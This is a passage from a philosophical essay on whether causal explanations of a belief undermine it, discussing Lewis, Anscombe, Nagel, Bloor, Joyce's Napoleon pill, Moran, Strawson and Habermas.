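When Anscombe's paper was published, Lewis added a note accepting that "valid" was a bad word for what he meant. He rewrote the chapter for the 1960 edition of *Miracles*. *The Second Edition of Miracles* (2013) points out that he changed its title from "The Self-Contradiction of the Naturalist" to the milder "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism", and replaced "irrational" with "nonrational". By Smilde's count, he kept the first six paragraphs and replaced the other ten with twenty-five new ones.

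Lewis begins the new part by separating the "because" of causes from the "because" of grounds. "Grandfather is ill today because he ate lobster yesterday" gives a cause, while "Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet" gives a ground. Lewis argues that a ground can't lead someone to believe something just by being a ground, or people would believe everything that follows from what they already believe. The person has to *see* that it is a ground. But if earlier physical causes were enough to produce the belief, Lewis argues, it would have occurred whether or not there was a ground to see.

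Using a distinction from the philosopher Victor Reppert, Smilde says that Lewis threatened his readers with scepticism in 1947, but in 1960 mostly took for granted that people can reason and asked what could explain this. A critic writing for Internet Infidels also finds it unclear whether Lewis still thought in 1960 that naturalism defeats itself.

The revised argument is better because it concerns the basing relation. Lewis asks how evidence's support for a belief could help produce that belief, which is also the puzzle about Inspector Mallet and the handkerchief. His last step still assumes that a complete explanation excludes all others, as Malcolm did with the man on the ladder and as Kim tried to show more rigorously with the exclusion argument. The step fails if seeing the ground *is* one of the physical causes. The voltages in the till are enough to produce the display, but it doesn't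 follow that the till would have displayed 42 whatever numbers the assistant had entered.

In 1981, Anscombe called the revision a real improvement but complained that nobody had yet explained the connection between grounds and the actual occurrence of a belief. Part of the answer may be the kind of test that distinguished the two jurors, in which we weaken the evidence and see whether the belief goes away.

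*The Consequences of Neurophysiological Materialism* extends the argument to experience, arguing that if physical causes completely explain my belief that I am experiencing red, then the experience is dispensable and can't be my ground for the belief. It mentions blind people, described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who are completely convinced that they can see. Such cases show that a brain can produce a belief about an experience without the experience, but not that this happens in everyone else. An engineer could explain every sound from a telephone by the currents in the wire, and a fault might occasionally produce something like a voice. But when the line is working, what we hear still depends on what the caller says.

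### Nagel on getting outside

The atheist philosopher Thomas Nagel defended a related claim about reason in *The Last Word* (1997). We can step back from many of our beliefs and see what caused them. A man may notice that he thinks his home town's bread is the best in the country because he grew up eating it, and stop arguing about it. Nagel holds that we can't treat our reasoning as a whole this way.

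Suppose someone claims that we accept simple arithmetic only because evolution gave us brains of a certain kind. To decide whether this is true, we have to ask what the evidence is and whether the conclusion follows from it. This requires logic, and probably some counting, which we use because they seem correct, not because we have observed that we are inclined to use them. Any attempt to assess the simplest logical thoughts must also use them, so we can never regard them as nothing more than habits.

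Nagel doesn't deny that reasoning has an evolutionary history. He thinks that people who accept such a history must still be able to believe that they follow the rules of logic because the rules are correct, and not merely because their biology makes them. If accepting the history meant giving up that belief, they would also lose their reason for accepting the history.

Nagel has a good argument that no causal explanation of reasoning could be decisive. It leaves open whether such an explanation could be complete, because the reasoning we use to assess it might itself be a physical process. Critics object that a way of thinking isn't correct just because we can't get outside it, since a creature that reasoned badly might be equally stuck. Nagel can answer that we rely on our own reasoning to judge that the creature's is bad. If the critics add that ours might be bad too, they can't say what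 would be wrong with it without using it. This answer doesn't prove that our reasoning is sound, but it leaves the critics without an argument that it isn't.

### The strong programme

The Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor thought scholars had exempted reasoning from causal explanation for too long. Historians of science often explained mistakes by ambition or religious prejudice but treated seeing the truth as if it needed no explanation. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), Bloor proposed a "strong programme" for the sociology of knowledge, in which sociologists should look for the causes of beliefs and be impartial between true and false beliefs and between rational and irrational ones. They should explain both sides by the same types of cause, and be ready to explain their own theories the same way.

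Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier both studied the gas we call oxygen, but Priestley took it to be air without phlogiston. Since they studied the same gas, the gas alone can't explain why only Lavoisier came to believe in oxygen. A historian also has to look at what each man already believed, how he had learned to do experiments, and what he wanted from a theory.

Critics said that Bloor's programme refuted itself because his own beliefs would also have social causes. He replied that this objection wrongly assumes a belief with social causes must be mistaken. On this point he is much closer to Anscombe than to Lewis.

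The philosopher Larry Laudan criticized the programme in "The Pseudo-Science of Science?" (1981) for deciding in advance that rational and irrational beliefs have the same types of cause. If some people weigh the evidence before they believe something and others don't, the causes of their beliefs may differ in kind, and whether they do is a matter for research. Laudan had little objection to treating true and false beliefs alike, since people can have excellent evidence for something false, as ancient astronomers did for thinking the earth stood still.

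The example of the two jurors supports Laudan. If we call both the evidence and the horoscope social causes, since people give testimony and write horoscopes, we can no longer explain why only one juror has doubts when the witness confesses to lying.

Bloor could answer that the jurors' community taught them to count testimony as evidence, and that another community might have relied on astrology. In a 1982 paper, he and Barry Barnes denied that any standards of rationality are independent of particular cultures. The teaching helps explain why modern juries listen to witnesses, but it doesn't show that astrology identifies murderers as well as testimony does, just as the gamblers' success in teaching their children to expect tails doesn't show that tails is likely.

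Bloor's symmetry principle is good advice to historians, who shouldn't treat the truth of a belief as an explanation of why someone held it. But the principle doesn't rule out explaining a belief by the good reasons for it, and such an explanation may itself be causal. A chemist who has learned everything about the upbringing of Priestley and Lavoisier also still has to decide whether phlogiston exists.

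### The Napoleon pill

Some causal explanations of a belief should clearly make us doubt it. In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce imagines one pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo and another that makes them believe he won. You have always believed that he lost, and then you discover that someone once slipped you the first pill. Joyce says this discovery should undermine your faith in the belief. It puts the belief "on the dubious list", though it doesn't show that the belief is false (Napoleon did lose).

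*When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* describes the usual form of debunking arguments. The first premise is that a certain process explains our belief and would have led us to hold it whether or not it was true. The second is that if we learn this about a belief, we should abandon it.

The first premise is true of the pill, which would have caused the same belief if Napoleon had won. It is false of neural state N, because in good light a blue tie would not have produced N in Jones, and he would not have said "This is green". The tie's colour helps cause N, whereas the battle plays no part in how the pill produces its belief. Learning how reliable N is might even make Jones more confident that the tie is green.

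The second premise is less secure. In *You just believe that because* (2010), Roger White asks how discovering a belief's causes could undermine it. He distinguishes discoveries that take away the believer's justification from discoveries that she never had any, and both from reassessing the evidence. A woman who says "I only believe this because of how I was brought up" has often gone back to the evidence and found it weak, in which case the weak evidence changed her mind, rather than the fact about her upbringing. In White's view, the mere fact that someone would have held a belief even if it were false doesn't make it unjustified, because a false belief can be justified too. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, gives another reason not to require that a belief's truth help explain why someone holds it. We are justified in believing that the sun will rise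 tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise has not caused anyone to believe it.

Another possible explanation of what is wrong with the pill comes from McBrayer (2018), who suggests in *The Epistemology of Genealogies* asking whether the belief's causal history runs through the believer's evidence. A driver believes her tank is full because the gauge reads "full". If a friend tests the gauge and finds it accurate, she has more reason for her belief than before. If he finds that the wire to the tank is broken, she loses her reason and should suspend judgment. If the factory fitted the float the wrong way round, so that the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, she loses her reason and also gains one for thinking the tank is empty.

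The chemist August Kekulé is said to have first thought that benzene is a ring after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail, but his evidence for it came from later experiments. Bringing up the dream would have been a silly objection to those experiments. McBrayer concludes that when a belief's history bypasses the evidence, and its source is no better or worse than chance, learning the history should make no difference.

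This seems right for someone who took the pill as a child and has since read three books about Waterloo. But most people can't remember how they learned that Napoleon lost. They assume they got it from a teacher or a book, and this assumption is a large part of what entitles them to rely on the belief. Finding out about the pill removes the assumption, so the discovery can matter even to someone who could not have named any evidence that it undermines.

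The pill is also unusual in giving us a reason to expect error. As Srinivasan points out in *The Archimedean Urge*, everything we believe depends on contingent facts such as where we were born and how we were educated, and this alone doesn't make any of it false or unjustified. A girl may know about Waterloo only because her family moved to a town with a good history teacher, but the teacher is still a good source. Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that evidence of an irrelevant influence should make us less confident only to the extent that it gives us good reason, independent of the belief, to think we are mistaken. The existence of a second pill with the opposite effect provides such a reason, but the move to a new town does not.

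Joyce's real target was morality. He argued that humans evolved the capacity for moral judgment because it helped them cooperate, and that this explanation works whether or not any moral judgments are true. Evolution supplies only the capacity, so he also imagined a pill that gives people the *concept* of Napoleon and leaves random events to determine what they believe about him. Sinclair replies that an explanation of a belief can leave the believed fact unmentioned and still include what that fact consists of. If Jo believes that the water in her pipes has frozen, we can explain her belief by saying that the H₂O in them has frozen, without using the word "water", and this does not undermine her belief. Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality*, also rejects Joyce's reasons for thinking that moral intuitions are untrustworthy.

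Whether Sinclair's reply saves morality depends on whether moral facts are related to natural facts in a similar way, which philosophers dispute. The reply is easier to apply to Jones. The physiologist may describe the light that reached Jones's eyes without using the word "green", but whatever colours turn out to be, green ties and blue ties send different light to the eye in good conditions.

Even the story about the pill, like the physiologist's findings about the shop's lamps, bears on what to believe only when combined with a norm. It also leaves open who won the battle, so anyone who wants to know will have to look it up.

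### Deciding what to believe

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran explains why people can't normally answer questions about what they believe by studying themselves. He starts from an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks me whether I think there will be a third world war, I consider governments and armies, much as I would if asked whether there *will* be one. I don't search my mind for a belief. Moran thinks this is because I am making up my mind, and I settle what I believe by settling what is true. He doesn't mean that people can believe whatever they choose, since what is true is seldom up to them.

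Suppose a physiologist has never been wrong about what a juror will conclude. During a trial, she tells one juror, "You will conclude that he is innocent." The juror may well accept this prediction, but she can't adopt it as her verdict, because she has to decide whether the defendant did it. If she stopped weighing the evidence and waited to see which belief she ended up with, she would no longer be reaching a conclusion, which is what the physiologist predicted she would do. So an explanation that is sufficient to predict someone's belief doesn't settle the question for that person.

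Moran discusses a similar case from Jean-Paul Sartre, about a gambler who has sincerely resolved to stop. When he nears the tables, he looks for his resolution as if it were a barrier that might or might not hold him back. He treats it as evidence about what he will do, and to that extent he is no longer resolved.

People sometimes use their own inclinations as evidence. An experienced nurse who feels that a baby is ill, and can't say why, may reasonably trust the feeling because such feelings have been right before. This is an exception to the idea that we always look outwards, but it doesn't make the causal explanation decisive, because she still has to judge whether her record is good enough to rely on. Moran's account concerns what to believe, not how a belief arose, so it is compatible with evidence that people often give mistaken explanations of their choices.

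### Reasoning with someone and managing him

In his lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson described a related difference in how we treat other people. If someone treads on my hand by accident, Strawson observes, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but I resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Resentment, gratitude and forgiveness belong to what Strawson calls the participant attitude, which we take towards people we are involved with. We can also take an "objective attitude", in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We do this with people who are badly deranged, and sometimes with anyone, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of involvement. If our attitude to a man is wholly objective, Strawson writes, we may talk to him or even negotiate with him, but we "cannot reason with him" and can at most pretend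 to.

Strawson's subject was moral responsibility, but his distinction also applies to belief. When Jones calls the tie green, the shopkeeper can ask him how he knows and may change her own mind because of his answer. She can also treat the remark as a symptom and ask what caused it. Finding out that he is colour-blind would give her a particular reason to do this, but learning that his remark had causes would not, since all remarks have causes, including those of people with perfect eyesight.

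Strawson thought that even a proof of determinism would not lead people to give up participant attitudes altogether. They are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships, and they excuse people for special reasons, such as ignorance or illness, rather than for being determined. A critic can object that being unable to give up an attitude doesn't make it justified. This is a serious objection to Strawson's defence of resentment, but it has less force against reasoning, because anyone who tried to *persuade* the shopkeeper to treat all remarks as symptoms would be asking her to make an exception for his own.

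Jürgen Habermas used this point against the German neuroscientists Wolf Singer and Gerhard Roth, who had argued that the brain determines what people do and that free will is an illusion. They drew on experiments in which Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it. Electrical activity in the participants' brains began to build up roughly half a second before the movement, and about a third of a second before the moment when they said they first felt the urge to move. In "The Language Game of Responsible Agency and the Problem of Free Will" (2007), Habermas objects that nobody has a reason to flex a wrist at one moment rather than the next. A person deciding whether to take a job weighs considerations for days, and Habermas thinks her freedom consists in letting reasons guide her will. Libet's participants made this kind of decision only when they agreed to take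 part.

Habermas accepts that there is only one world and that human beings are part of nature, but he denies that the observer's way of understanding them could replace the participant's. A neuroscientist observes brains, but to establish a result she has to give her colleagues reasons, consider their objections and sometimes admit that they are right. She can't do this while regarding them only as objects of study. So even the most objective account of human beings depends on people taking one another's reasons seriously.

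Singer could reply that arguments also work through neurons, and that a colleague who changes her mind has had her brain changed by what she heard. Habermas doesn't need to deny this. His argument shows that science couldn't proceed without the participant's standpoint, which counts against treating a causal explanation as exclusive or decisive, but it doesn't show that any process in the brain lacks a physical cause. He also suggests that a shared culture, with the reasons it contains, helps to programme individual brains. A neuroscientist can agree, since people pass on culture by speaking and writing, which affect other people's brains through the ears and eyes.

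### You are here

The naturalists' general reply to Nagel, Moran, Strawson and Habermas is that their arguments concern standpoints and have no consequences for what exists. A map can show every street in a city, but a woman reading it still has to know where she is before she can use it, and adding another street wouldn't help. Similarly, the physiologist's account can include every event in Jones's brain without answering the question he faces when he wonders whether the tie is green. The physiologist hasn't missed some further event outside nature, because her account already includes, under another description, his making up his mind, just as the map already includes the place where the woman is standing.

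This answer works against anyone who argues, as Lewis did, from what a reasoner must presuppose to the existence of something beyond nature. A person deciding what to believe can't treat the decision as already made, but a brain can be making a decision without being anything more than a brain. Strawson himself came to a similar view of the two attitudes in *Skepticism and Naturalism* (1985), where he argued that neither gives us the only true picture of human beings, and that they contradict each other only if we assume that one of them must.

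The comparison with the map is less helpful for norms. Once someone tells the woman she is at the station, she can find the station on the map. But the physiologist's account may have no corresponding place for the fact that Jones *ought* to believe the tie is green. Whether it does depends on whether norms reduce to natural facts, and we can't settle that by reflecting on standpoints.

A naturalist who gives this answer must also accept a limit on what she can say to Jones. If she tells him, "You only think the tie is green because of what happened in your visual cortex," the causal claim may be true, but the "only" needs a separate argument. If she wants him to change his mind, she has to tell him more, for instance that the same thing happens in his cortex when he looks at white ties under the shop's new lamps.
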